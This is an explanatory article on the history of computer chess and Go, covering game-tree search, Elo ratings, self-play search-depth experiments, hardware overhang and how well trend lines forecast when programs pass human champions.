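# What computer chess and Go show about predicting when AI passes human level

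## How chess programs search and how playing strength is measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice or hidden cards. Computers have played full games of chess since the late 1950s and Go since about 1970, at first no better than beginners. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Programs now play both games far better than any person.

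People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) study the history of computer chess and Go because researchers can measure machines on the same scales as human players, using numerical ratings in chess and grades in Go. The records run from beginner level to well past the champions. During the same decades, chess masters and programmers publicly predicted when machines would win. Researchers can therefore check whether machines passed human level gradually or in a jump, and whether anyone could have known the date beforehand. For most abilities, these questions are too vague to check. They now come up for other abilities, some of them dangerous, that AI developers hope to predict early enough to prepare safeguards.

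Most of the evidence relates a program's computing power to its rating, so this section explains how chess programs use extra computing power and what a rating measures.

### Searching a game tree

The legal moves in a chess position, the opponent's legal replies to each, and so on form a branching structure called the game tree. Each position that a program examines in the tree is a node. A ply is one move by one player, so what chess players call a move, a turn for each side, is two plies. Arthur Samuel introduced the term "ply" in a 1959 paper on machine learning, as Marsland notes in *Computer Chess and Search* (1991).

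No computer can search the whole tree of possible moves in chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. That gives roughly 1,000 possible continuations after each side has moved once, and about 10^120 over a 40-move game. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

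Shannon's solution was to stop the search at a fixed depth and estimate which side stands better there. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's sample formula scores each side and takes the difference. A side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each badly placed pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each available move. The program then works back from the deepest positions to the current one, assuming each side picks its best move. This procedure is called minimax. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with a score of +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

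The evaluation is crude, but searching deeper makes up for some of this. Suppose the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's. The formula scores White a whole queen ahead, though Black will recapture on the next ply. A search one ply deeper includes the recapture. Most programs also follow captures and other forcing moves beyond the set depth until the position settles, so a "six-ply" search goes deeper than six plies along some lines.

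### What another ply costs

With 30 moves per position, plain minimax does 30 times as much work for each additional ply. Shannon estimated that searching three moves by each side, or six plies, would take about a billion evaluations. At one evaluation per microsecond, a single move would take over 16 minutes, and Shannon still expected the machine to play weakly.

Alpha-beta pruning removes much of this work without changing the answer. In Shannon's example, the program calculates that White's first move secures +1. Suppose the first reply it then examines to the second move is worth −7 to White. Black can hold White to −7 or worse, so White will not play that move, and the program skips the other two replies. If the first reply it examines to the third move is worth −6, it skips the other two there as well. It has then evaluated five final positions instead of nine.

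Five is the minimum for a tree of that shape. Marsland gives a formula that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975. If every position has W moves and the search goes D plies deep, a program that always tries the best move first must still evaluate

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For W = 3 and D = 2 that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Chess has about 35 moves per position by the count Marsland uses, and at six plies the formula gives 85,749 positions, against 1.8 billion for plain minimax. The growth is still exponential, but slower. Two more plies multiply the work by about 35, so one ply multiplies it by the square root of 35, or 5.9, on average.

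Real programs were close to this. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the factor at about 6 for alpha-beta with well-ordered moves. Gillogly, who wrote the early chess program TECH, recalled in a Usenet post that it needed 25 times the speed to search two plies deeper, a factor of 5 per ply. The usual figure for the early programs is 5.5. A program can reduce the factor slightly by storing positions it has already searched, since different move orders often lead to the same position.

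Later programs cut the factor much further. They search unpromising moves to a reduced depth, or let the opponent move twice in a row and prune the line if the opponent is still losing. These shortcuts can miss good moves, but in practice the gain in depth outweighs the errors. Regan reports that such methods bring the factor below 2. Searching one ply deeper therefore takes less than one doubling of speed for a modern program, compared with more than two for a program of around 1980.

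### The Elo scale

The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After an event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less.

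Experimenters who have only match results use the formula in reverse, to estimate the rating difference from the score. A program that scores 15 points out of 20 against another has 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. But in a match of only 20 games with no draws, chance alone produces an error of about ten percentage points in either direction, so the true lead could easily be 110 points or 300. The historical record has the same problem of few games. By Regan's count, humans and computers played notable games under tournament conditions only in the low hundreds over 40 years, with a dozen at most for any one version of a machine. The US Chess Federation labels a rating "provisional" if it rests on 25 games or fewer.

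Elo ratings have other limits. They are relative, so a rating of 2000 means nothing without a reference point. As Jones points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction. Elo ratings also assume transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption completely, and Elo ratings of its players would carry no information. Chess fits the assumption much better, but a machine with an odd weakness can still do worse against one opponent than its rating implies.

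A rating summarises results against a particular pool of opponents, and ratings in separate pools can diverge. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 with the world chess federation, FIDE, and 2473 with the US federation. Computers that play only each other form their own pool, and Regan warns that such games do not connect to the human scale. A computer rating of 3500 is comparable with a human rating of 2800 only to the extent that someone has linked the two pools, through games between computers and people or by a less direct method.

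### Plies, doublings and factors of ten

Some of the experiments measure rating points gained per ply, others per doubling of speed, and the recent ones mostly per tenfold increase in computing power. Converting points per ply to points per doubling requires the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the work. If that factor is 5.5, a ply equals 2.46 doublings, because 2^2.46 = 5.5. A gain of 250 points per ply is then about 100 points per doubling (250 / 2.46), which was also a common rule of thumb around 1980.

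In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted a line through the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which is a figure of the third kind. The table compares the common figures, assuming each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work.

| Reported gain | Points per ply | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase |
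|---|---|---|---|
| 250 per ply | 250 | 102 | 338 |
| 200 per ply | 200 | 81 | 270 |
| 100 per doubling | 246 | 100 | 332 |
| 242 per tenfold increase | 179 | 73 | 242 |

The 179 in the last row is only notional, because the later programs in that sample needed far less than 5.5 times the work to search one ply deeper.

If ratings rise by the same number of points each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor, the trend is log-linear, and the ratings lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. Even on such a trend, each further 100 points may take as much computing power as all the earlier ones together. Chess programmers use "diminishing returns" for a different pattern, in which each further ply or doubling adds fewer points than the last, so the line flattens.

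### The human range in chess and Go

A human beginner at chess has a rating of around 800, and the highest rating on record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, uses these ratings as the limits of human performance in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A player rated 2200 is informally considered a master, and FIDE requires 2400 for the title of international master and 2500 for grandmaster. The lower limit is less certain than the upper one, because AI Impacts took it from an encyclopedia, and the German federation's scale starts at about 500 and the American one at 100.

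Even with the narrower limits, the range spans 2,082 points. Under the formula, a beginner facing an opponent that much stronger would score about one point in 160,000 games. Nobody has tested the formula over such a large gap, which represents a long chain of players who each beat the next one down. If each doubling of speed adds 100 points, a program needs 21 doublings to cross the range, a roughly two-millionfold increase in speed. Going from the grandmaster title to Carlsen's record takes fewer than four doublings.

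Go players measure strength in grades. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then count up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9 dan. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives the grades in this order. When players of different strength meet, the weaker one may first place several stones on the board. These handicap stones let a program play a meaningful game against a much stronger player, so people used them to measure Go programs decades before any program could face a professional on equal terms.

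*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts grades and handicaps on one graph. It treats one amateur grade as one handicap stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone, and it counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½. On this scale, professional 1 dan equals amateur 6⅓ dan, and 30 kyu is 38 stones below professional 9 dan. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese players, counted as amateur 6 dan, each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 stones. Handtalk won two of the three games, which places it near 6 kyu, a middling amateur grade.

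These conversions are rougher than Elo ratings. They assume that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, and they mix national and online grading systems that differ considerably. The hardware used for the data points differs even more. At one event in 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for a match the following year. Thompson and colleagues then converted the grades to Elo ratings using the European Go Federation's formula. These ratings have a different zero point from chess ratings, so only rating differences within each game can be compared across the two games.

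### Three meanings of "smooth"

Whether machines passed human level smoothly or abruptly is three separate questions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether playing strength rose steadily with computing power. The second is whether it rose steadily with time. The third is whether results against the best humans changed slowly, with machines taking years to go from losing nearly every game to winning some and then nearly all.

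Progress per year can differ widely between games even when the return on computing power is nearly the same. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power added 242 points in chess and 246 in Go, yet chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year and Go programs 84. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs but only 49% among the Go programs, so the Go average leaves more room for jumps. Money alone can also make strength jump above its trend over time while it stays on its trend with computing power. If a company builds a chess machine with 100 times the computing power of its rivals, the trend of 242 points per tenfold increase predicts an immediate gain of 484 points, or about 13 years of progress at the historical pace. Forecasters call such a jump a discontinuity and measure its size in years of progress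 at the earlier rate.

A program's expected score against the champion follows the Elo curve, which is steep when their ratings are close and nearly flat when they are far apart. A program whose rating rises at a constant rate from 200 points below the champion's to 200 above goes from an expected score of 24% to one of 76%. That takes between ten and eleven years at the average pace for chess and less than five at the average pace for Go. When a program is far weaker than the champion, even a large, sudden gain in strength barely changes its results. If a program rose from 1000 to 1800 overnight, its expected score against a champion rated 2800 would go from about 0.003% to 0.3%, and it would still lose almost every game.

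## Programs that play against deeper-searching copies of themselves

Chess programs gained faster hardware and better software over the same decades, so their rising ratings do not show how much each contributed. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson (not the Thompson who fitted the 2022 trend line) tried to isolate the effect of searching deeper. He played copies of his chess machine Belle, then the world computer champion, against each other. One copy searched four plies and the other three, but they were otherwise identical, so only the extra ply and luck could explain the result. The four-ply copy scored 16 points in 20 games, or 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points. A five-ply copy then scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply copy, a lead of 168.

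A self-play experiment is a match between copies of one program that differ only in search depth, speed or time. It directly tests whether extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Most programmers expected diminishing returns, since a program that already finds good moves has fewer mistakes left for another ply of search to correct.

### The experiments from 1982 to 1997

Thompson's first experiment consisted of five matches between copies of a program searching one ply apart, from 4 plies against 3 up to 8 against 7. Each extra ply added an average of 246 points, with no sign of a decline at greater depths. The next year, Joe Condon and Thompson played every version of Belle from 4 to 9 plies against every other. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and the gains looked slightly smaller beyond 6 plies. Thompson used the results to estimate how deep a program would have to search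 to challenge for the world title.

Other programmers then ran the experiment on their own programs. Hans Berliner's group used the chess machine Hitech and a simplified version, Lotech. Jonathan Schaeffer used Phoenix, and Andreas Junghanns and colleagues used The Turk. Two experiments varied thinking time or speed instead of search depth. Szabo and Szabo gave copies of their program TechMate different amounts of thinking time on two linked Atari home computers. Mysliwietz ran Zugzwang, a program for parallel computers, on different numbers of processors, so that each copy was about twice as fast as the one before. The table follows Heinz's review in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000).

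| Year | Experimenters | Program | Copies compared | Games in all (per match) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Ken Thompson | Belle | 3 to 8 plies | 100 (20) | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Condon and Thompson | Belle | 4 to 9 plies | 300 (20) | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | Szabo and Szabo | TechMate | different thinking times | 6,882 (32 to 1,367) | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Berliner and colleagues | Hitech and Lotech | 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 (16) | 195 per ply (Hitech), 232 (Lotech) |
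| 1994 | Mysliwietz | Zugzwang | nine doublings of speed | 450 (50) | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Schaeffer | Phoenix | 3 to 9 plies | 120 (20) | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | Junghanns and colleagues | The Turk | 3 to 9 plies | 480 (80) | about 200 per ply |

If each extra ply took 5.5 times the work, Belle's two averages would be 100 and 88 points per doubling of work, close to Zugzwang's 109. TechMate's 156 is well above all three and would equal 384 points per ply at the same factor.

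Berliner's experiment also measured what chess knowledge was worth in plies. Lotech's evaluation function counted material, pieces near the centre and pawn structure, but left out king safety and other details that Hitech's included. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, typed out the full results in a Usenet discussion, *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999). When both programs searched to the same depth, Hitech scored between 12 and 13½ points out of 16. Lotech could make up for this by searching deeper. A five-ply Lotech drew its match with a four-ply Hitech, 8–8, and a six-ply Hitech beat an eight-ply Lotech 9–7 but lost to a nine-ply one 6½–9½. The missing knowledge was therefore worth between one and three plies. At 5.5 times the work per ply, two plies is a thirtyfold difference in computing power, so a self-play curve for one version of a program is little help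 in predicting where the next version will start.

By 1997 the experiments seemed to show that the gain from searching one ply deeper did not shrink as depth increased. For every program that had played at fixed depths, the deeper-searching copy scored roughly 70% to 80%, and the scores at 9 plies were no lower on average than those at 4.

### Too few games to see a bend

Heinz, who wrote the chess program DarkThought, accepted the averages but objected that the matches were far too short to reveal the shape of the curve. Mysliwietz had made the same criticism in 1994. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that score is

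s = √(w(1 − w) / n),

and the true winning probability lies within 1.96 standard errors of w with 95% confidence. For a score of 75% over 20 games, s is 0.097, so the interval runs from 56% to 94%. In rating points, the deeper copy's lead could be anything from 42 to 477.

Suppose returns did diminish, with the gain from each extra ply falling from 250 rating points at shallow depths to 150 at 9 plies. The deeper copy's expected score would fall from 81% to 70%, a difference of about two points in a 20-game match. Chance can move the result by up to 3.8 points in either direction. An experiment the size of Thompson's would usually have missed even a decline that large, and could easily have found one that did not exist.

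The longer matches narrow the range but don't settle the question. In an 80-game match, the length used in the experiment with The Turk, a score of 75% is consistent with a lead of anywhere from 111 to 295 points. The Turk's scores rose from 6 plies onwards, which would suggest increasing returns if taken at face value. Heinz calculated with 95% confidence that Zugzwang's true gain lay between 76 and 143 points. TechMate played enough games at short thinking times to give firm results. It showed a slight decline at longer ones, but its longest-thinking copies played too few games to confirm this. In the Usenet discussion, Heinz estimated that a match needs about 500 games to measure differences of 70 points and about 1,000 for differences of 40 to 50.

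Heinz also complained that researchers had not always said what "fixed depth" meant. A program that follows forcing lines beyond the set depth behaves quite differently from one that stops everywhere at the same ply. His other complaint was that nobody else could repeat the work, because all the programs were private and several needed special hardware.

### Whether errors hide the diminishing returns

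In Othello and checkers, programs gained less from each additional ply, as everyone expected. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that the matches concealed this because chess programs made so many errors at depths up to 9 plies. If both copies blunder often, the deeper one can use its extra ply to avoid or punish many blunders, so it keeps winning by the same margin. Long games add to this, since every extra move gives the weaker copy another chance to go wrong. On this account, the gain per ply should start to shrink once the programs search deep enough to make few mistakes. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) compared all three games and called the published straight-line results for chess misleading.

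Both sides agreed that returns from deeper search probably diminished, but they disagreed over whether anyone had yet shown it. Heinz doubted that the evidence would survive a rigorous statistical test. The argument about errors at least led to a prediction that longer matches at greater depths could check.

### Twenty-one thousand games with Fritz 6

Starting in December 1999, Heinz ran an experiment large enough to detect diminishing returns from deeper search. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs, to which its publisher, ChessBase, had added a self-play function at his request. Copies of Fritz played seven matches, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other, from 6 plies against 5 up to 12 against 11. As in a normal game, Fritz searched forcing lines beyond the set depth and cut short unpromising ones.

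Heinz kept conditions equal for both copies. Fritz chose openings at random from its own library, and the copies played each opening twice, swapping colours. Both had the same amount of memory for storing positions, and neither could learn from earlier games or consult endgame tables. In a separate match between two identical 8-ply copies, White scored 52.3% over 3,000 games, so the openings gave neither side much advantage.

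Heinz's first report, in May 2000, covered 14,650 games between unequal copies, with only 1,050 games in each of the three deepest matches. He later extended every match to 3,000 games, for a total of 21,000. The table shows the final results, which Guy Haworth tabulated in 2003 (Haworth, in *Self-Play*).

| Plies | Won by deeper copy | Drawn | Lost | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
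| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 |

The gain from one more ply halved between 7 and 12 plies. The seven gains from 5 to 12 plies add up to 890 points. A forecaster who extended a straight line through only the first two matches would have predicted 1,148.

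From the shorter matches in his first report, Heinz could already reject with 95% confidence the idea that the gain was constant across the whole range. He could not rule out one constant gain up to 8 plies and a smaller one from there to 12, though he thought this very unlikely because the scores fell so regularly.

Haworth then showed that Heinz's method had been too cautious. Heinz had checked whether the confidence intervals of different matches overlapped, which is a stricter test than asking whether the difference between two scores could be due to chance. Heinz had also treated each draw as half a win and half a loss. But a draw is a result in the middle, so a match with many draws varies less than the simple formula implies. If s is the score and d the share of draws, the variance per game is

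s(1 − s) − d/4.

For the match between 12 and 11 plies, the variance per game is 0.103 instead of 0.236. Calculated this way, the drop in score from 72.5% at 7 plies to 61.8% at 12 is almost 13 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it.

Some of the smaller steps are uncertain even with 3,000 games per match. Haworth was only 68% confident that the deeper copy's score really fell between the matches at 8 and 9 plies, and about 90% confident that it fell between those at 11 and 12. The first step is a rise, from 159 points to 169. Haworth left open whether this was chance or whether the value of an extra ply rises at very shallow depths, where play is close to random, before it starts to fall.

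The same correction makes the estimates from the early experiments slightly more precise. If 30% of the games in a 20-game match are drawn, roughly the share in Fritz's shallowest match, a score of 75% corresponds to a lead of 73 to 376 points. That range is narrower than Heinz's but still far too wide to distinguish a straight line from a bend.

### What the draws suggest

The deeper copy of Fritz lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth. As both copies searched deeper, its wins fell from 56% to 35% and its draws rose from 31% to 53%, so it was drawing some games that it would have won at shallower depths. Junghanns and colleagues would predict this pattern if the weaker copy made fewer errors as the depth increased. The results don't support their point about long games, because the games in Heinz's first report averaged between 63 and 68 moves at every depth. The steady loss rate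 is unexplained. If extra depth removed errors from both sides equally, the deeper copy should lose less often too. Haworth listed the missing trend as an open question.

If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most chess experts believe, then as both copies search deeper, the score between them must approach 50% and the gain from each extra ply must approach zero. Fritz was still well short of that point at 12 plies.

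According to a remark on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page, such figures do not show diminishing returns. Going from 5 plies to 6 increases depth by 20%, but going from 11 to 12 increases it by only 9%, so the fair comparison for 6 against 5 would be 12 against 10. By that standard Fritz shows no decline, since its last two gains add up to 176 points, slightly more than the 159 it gained from the sixth ply. However, going from 10 plies to 12 multiplies the work twice, while going from 5 to 6 multiplies it once. For a forecast based on computing power, comparing single plies is therefore the right test, provided that each ply multiplies the work by about the same factor, and on that test Fritz's returns fell.

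The drop in Fritz's gain per doubling of computing power depends on how much each extra ply multiplied the work. That multiple is only about 2 in ProDeo, a later program by Ed Schröder. If it was 3 for Fritz, the gain fell from 107 points per doubling to 53, and if it was 5.5, from 69 to 34. Fritz's smaller gains per ply therefore do not prove that it used computing power less well than Belle did. Later matches that doubled thinking time directly, such as those in *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9*, also showed shrinking gains.

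### How often a deeper search changes the move

Self-play matches at great depth take months of computer time. In 1985 Monroe Newborn proposed a faster test. Programs usually search a position to one ply, then two, then three, and choose a preferred move after each search. An extra ply can improve play only if it changes that move. Newborn had Belle search 447 positions to 11 plies and counted how often the preferred move changed at each depth. The counts closely matched the gains in Thompson's matches, and Newborn suggested that the frequency of these changes could be used to estimate the gain in strength.

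Chess programmers call these "go deep" experiments. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran one on Crafty, searching 347 positions to 14 plies. Between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply still changed Crafty's chosen move in 15% to 17% of positions, and the rate hardly declined. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with DarkThought and got similar results, with the two programs averaging about 16% at 11 to 14 plies.

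Many of these changes are trivial. A program often alternates between two equally good moves, preferring one at even depths and the other at odd depths. To separate these changes from real discoveries, Heinz also counted "fresh" moves, which the program had not preferred after any earlier round (*Experimental Results*, 1999). They made up 30% to 50% of the changes at every depth, so both programs were still regularly finding fresh moves at 14 plies.

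DarkThought's rate of new best moves dropped to 13.7% in the last round, but the test was too small to show whether this was the start of a decline. Heinz had only 343 positions after removing duplicates, and with a rate near 16% the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Steenhuisen (2005) had Crafty search more positions to greater depths, reaching 20 plies on the earlier positions and 18 plies on a set of 4,500 from the opening. Over this longer range, the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions nearer the end of the game. The flat rates of the 1990s, like the straight lines from the early self-play matches, came from too little data over too short a range.

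The two methods also measure different things. Crafty and DarkThought changed their chosen move at a nearly constant rate over depths where Fritz's gain per ply was falling. These are different programs, so the contrast is only suggestive, but both results could hold because a count of changed moves gives the same weight to a switch that saves the game and to one that slightly improves a good position. If changes at greater depths matter less, the count can stay level while the gain in strength declines.

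Guid and Bratko (2007) examined what the decline depends on, using three programs (Crafty, Rybka and Shredder) and more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The decline varied with how far ahead one side was and how good the program's evaluation function was, and to a lesser extent with the stage of the game and the number of pieces left. The curve for Fritz is therefore not a general law for chess programs, let alone for other games. Improving a program's evaluation function may change how much it gains from searching deeper, as well as its starting strength.

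### From self-play to human ratings

Self-play may produce larger rating gaps than the same copies would show against other opponents. The deeper copy uses the same evaluation function as the shallower one but sees further, so the shallower copy has no strengths to offset the extra ply. A human or a different program can win by understanding a position that both copies misjudge. Berliner's group raised doubts about the size of self-play gaps in 1990, and their own results hint at the problem. The nine-ply Hitech beat the eight-ply version 13–3, but the two did about equally well against the nine-ply Lotech, scoring 13½ and 14 points out of 16. With so few games, the difference between these results could be chance.

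One remedy is to measure every copy against the same outside opponents. Alsakka (2026) did this with a small neural-network program and a set of Stockfish opponents, and found about 55 points per doubling of search. That is half the figure for Zugzwang, but the two programs differ too much for us to tell from this how much self-play exaggerates the gain from deeper search.

The second limitation matters more for predicting when a machine will pass human level. Self-play ratings can't be placed on the human scale until at least one copy has been rated in games against people, and any error in the gain per ply then grows with the distance from that copy's rating. Suppose a program is rated 2200 at 8 plies and self-play indicates a gain of 200 points per ply. It should reach 2800, the level of a world champion, at 11 plies. If the gain against human opponents is really 150 points, it will need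 12 plies. The extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, which is almost two and a half doublings of speed, so the program would reach 2800 about five years later than predicted if speed doubles every two years. Diminishing returns of the kind Heinz measured would delay it further.

Diogo Ferreira's *The Impact of Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013) related the search depths of one program, Houdini, to human ratings. On Ferreira's scale, Houdini plays at about 1970 when it searches 6 plies and about 2890 when it searches 20, a gain of about 66 points per ply. It reaches grandmaster level at about 14 plies and Carlsen's record rating at about 20. The scale rises by the same amount with each ply, so it averages out any differences in the gain at different depths.

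The same search depth does not give the same rating in different programs. Thompson later put Belle at about 2300 when it searched 8 plies, while Houdini rates only about 2100 on Ferreira's scale at that depth. Houdini was a far stronger program, but it reached each nominal depth by skipping most of the positions that Belle examined. This let it search many more plies in the time available, though each ply added less strength.

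## One program run at many computing speeds

Experimenters can also run the same program with different limits on the number of nodes it may examine before each move. Halving the limit has nearly the same effect as running the program on a computer half as fast, so one modern machine can approximate the computers of any past year. Unlike matches at fixed depth, this method requires no conversion from plies to computing power.

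### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) used this method to find out how well a modern program would have played on old computers. The program was Stockfish 8, released in 2016 and one of the strongest without a neural network. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches against slower copies of the program and against a series of older programs, whose known ratings set the rating scale. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each node limit to a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and each speed to a year.

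At the speed of a 2019 computer, about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS, and below Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 processor, introduced in 1994, reached 70 MIPS. With the right software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did so with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips.

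Forecasters use the term hardware overhang when better software could reach a much higher level on computing power that is already available. Hippke measured it by comparing the speeds that Stockfish 8 and programs of the time needed to reach a given rating. At its widest, the gap was a factor of 100 to 1,000, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. It narrowed on the very slow computers of the 1980s.

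The overhang also shows how far strength would have jumped if the software improvements had arrived all at once. Rebel 6, a leading commercial program, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, a slightly faster processor than the 486. Replacing it with Stockfish 8 would have added more than 400 points, or over 11 years of progress at the average historical pace. In reality the improvements came gradually over two decades.

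Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) gives the steps of a second version. Stockfish 8 has a rating of 3302 on CCRL, a list based on games between programs, when it examines about 17.5 million nodes per move. Hippke matched that copy against one with half the time, and kept halving the time in this way, 12 times in all. The slowest copy examined 4,300 nodes per move and had a rating of 1903. Doubling its speed added 335 points, while the last doubling, to 17.5 million nodes per move, added 14.

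This version put the crossing on 1997 hardware instead of 1994. Commercial programs reached the same level on ordinary computers only around 2006, so the gap was again about ten years. The 1997 date is rough. In the new results, a rating of 2850 takes about 83,000 nodes per move. By Hippke's list of speeds, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 140,000 nodes in the 22.5 seconds allowed, which suggests a date before 1995. Hippke accepts that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by "a factor of a few". A factor of four is an error of four years if speed doubles every two years.

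Hippke also gave every copy the same amount of memory for storing positions, probably more than the older computers had. Tests on the Stockfish project's *Useful data* page suggest the extra memory matters little. Cutting the memory from 64 megabytes to 1 weakened Stockfish 15.1 by about 48 points in games with a minute per side, and cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 weakened it by 95 points in games four times as long. A slow computer examines fewer positions, so it should lose less from such a cut.

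### A worked forecast with Houdini 3

The Stockfish 8 results are noisy because many of the matches had only 100 games. Laskos (2013) reported a less noisy experiment with the program Houdini 3 in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. He played about 5,000 games for each of the first six doublings and 1,000 to 2,000 for each of the rest. The gain per doubling fell from 303 rating points, between 2,000 and 4,000 nodes per move, to 79 points, between 2 million and 4 million. The matches measure only rating differences, so Hippke later assumed a rating of 3200 at the highest node count and subtracted the gains to get the other ratings.

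Suppose a forecaster knows only the ratings up to 32,000 nodes, where Houdini reaches 2308, and wants to predict when it will reach 2850. The table compares two forecasts with the measured ratings. One extends a straight line, and the other assumes that gains keep shrinking at the rate seen so far, with each about 88% of the one before.

| Nodes per move | Gain from last doubling | Measured rating | Straight-line forecast | Shrinking-gains forecast |
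|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | – | 1280 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 303 | 1583 | – | – |
| 8,000 | 280 | 1863 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 237 | 2100 | – | – |
| 32,000 | 208 | 2308 | – | – |
| 64,000 | 179 | 2487 | 2565 | 2491 |
| 128,000 | 156 | 2643 | 2822 | 2653 |
| 256,000 | 136 | 2779 | 3079 | 2796 |
| 512,000 | 134 | 2913 | 3336 | 2922 |
| 1,024,000 | 115 | 3028 | 3593 | 3033 |
| 2,048,000 | 93 | 3121 | 3850 | 3131 |
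| 4,096,000 | 79 | 3200 | 4107 | 3218 |

The four known doublings added 1,028 points, or 257 each. Houdini needs another 542 points to reach 2850. At 257 points per doubling, that takes 2.1 doublings, so the straight line reaches 2850 at about 140,000 nodes. The measured ratings reach it at about 370,000 nodes, 1.4 doublings later. If speed doubles every two years, the forecaster expects to wait about four years but waits seven.

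An error of three years in the date is modest for a technology forecast, but the same line badly overestimates the program's strength beyond that point. At 4 million nodes it is about 900 rating points too high, and a player with the predicted rating would score more than 99% against the real program.

The predicted date is fairly accurate because 2850 is on a steep part of the curve, not far above the last known rating. By 370,000 nodes the line is about 365 points too high, but it climbs 257 points per doubling, so the error is only 1.4 doublings. If the best human had a rating of 3200, the line would put the crossing at about 355,000 nodes instead of 4.1 million, and the forecast would be seven years too early. The forecaster could not have known from the first five ratings alone how flat the curve would be at the champion's level.

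Allowing for shrinking gains removes nearly all of the error. The adjusted forecast reaches 2850 at about 345,000 nodes and is only 18 points too high at the top. But a forecaster must first measure the decline, which took Laskos thousands of games per match. The decline might not have shown up at all in matches of 20 games, like Thompson's.

Even good data do not determine the curve far beyond the measured range. Laskos fitted a formula to the Houdini results and calculated that perfect play would be rated about 4870. Another forum member added up the gains from Laskos's simpler rule of thumb for the same data and got between 4540 and 4590. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos estimated a limit of about 4000 for a different program, Komodo 5.

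A straight-line forecast can also be far too low if it is based only on the weakest copies of a program. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, found that Stockfish gained 40 points when its limit rose from 100 nodes to 200, but 286 when it rose from 3,125 to 6,250. The gain was 286 again for the next doubling, then fell, reaching about 28 at 100 million nodes. Haworth had left open whether returns rise like this in very shallow searches.

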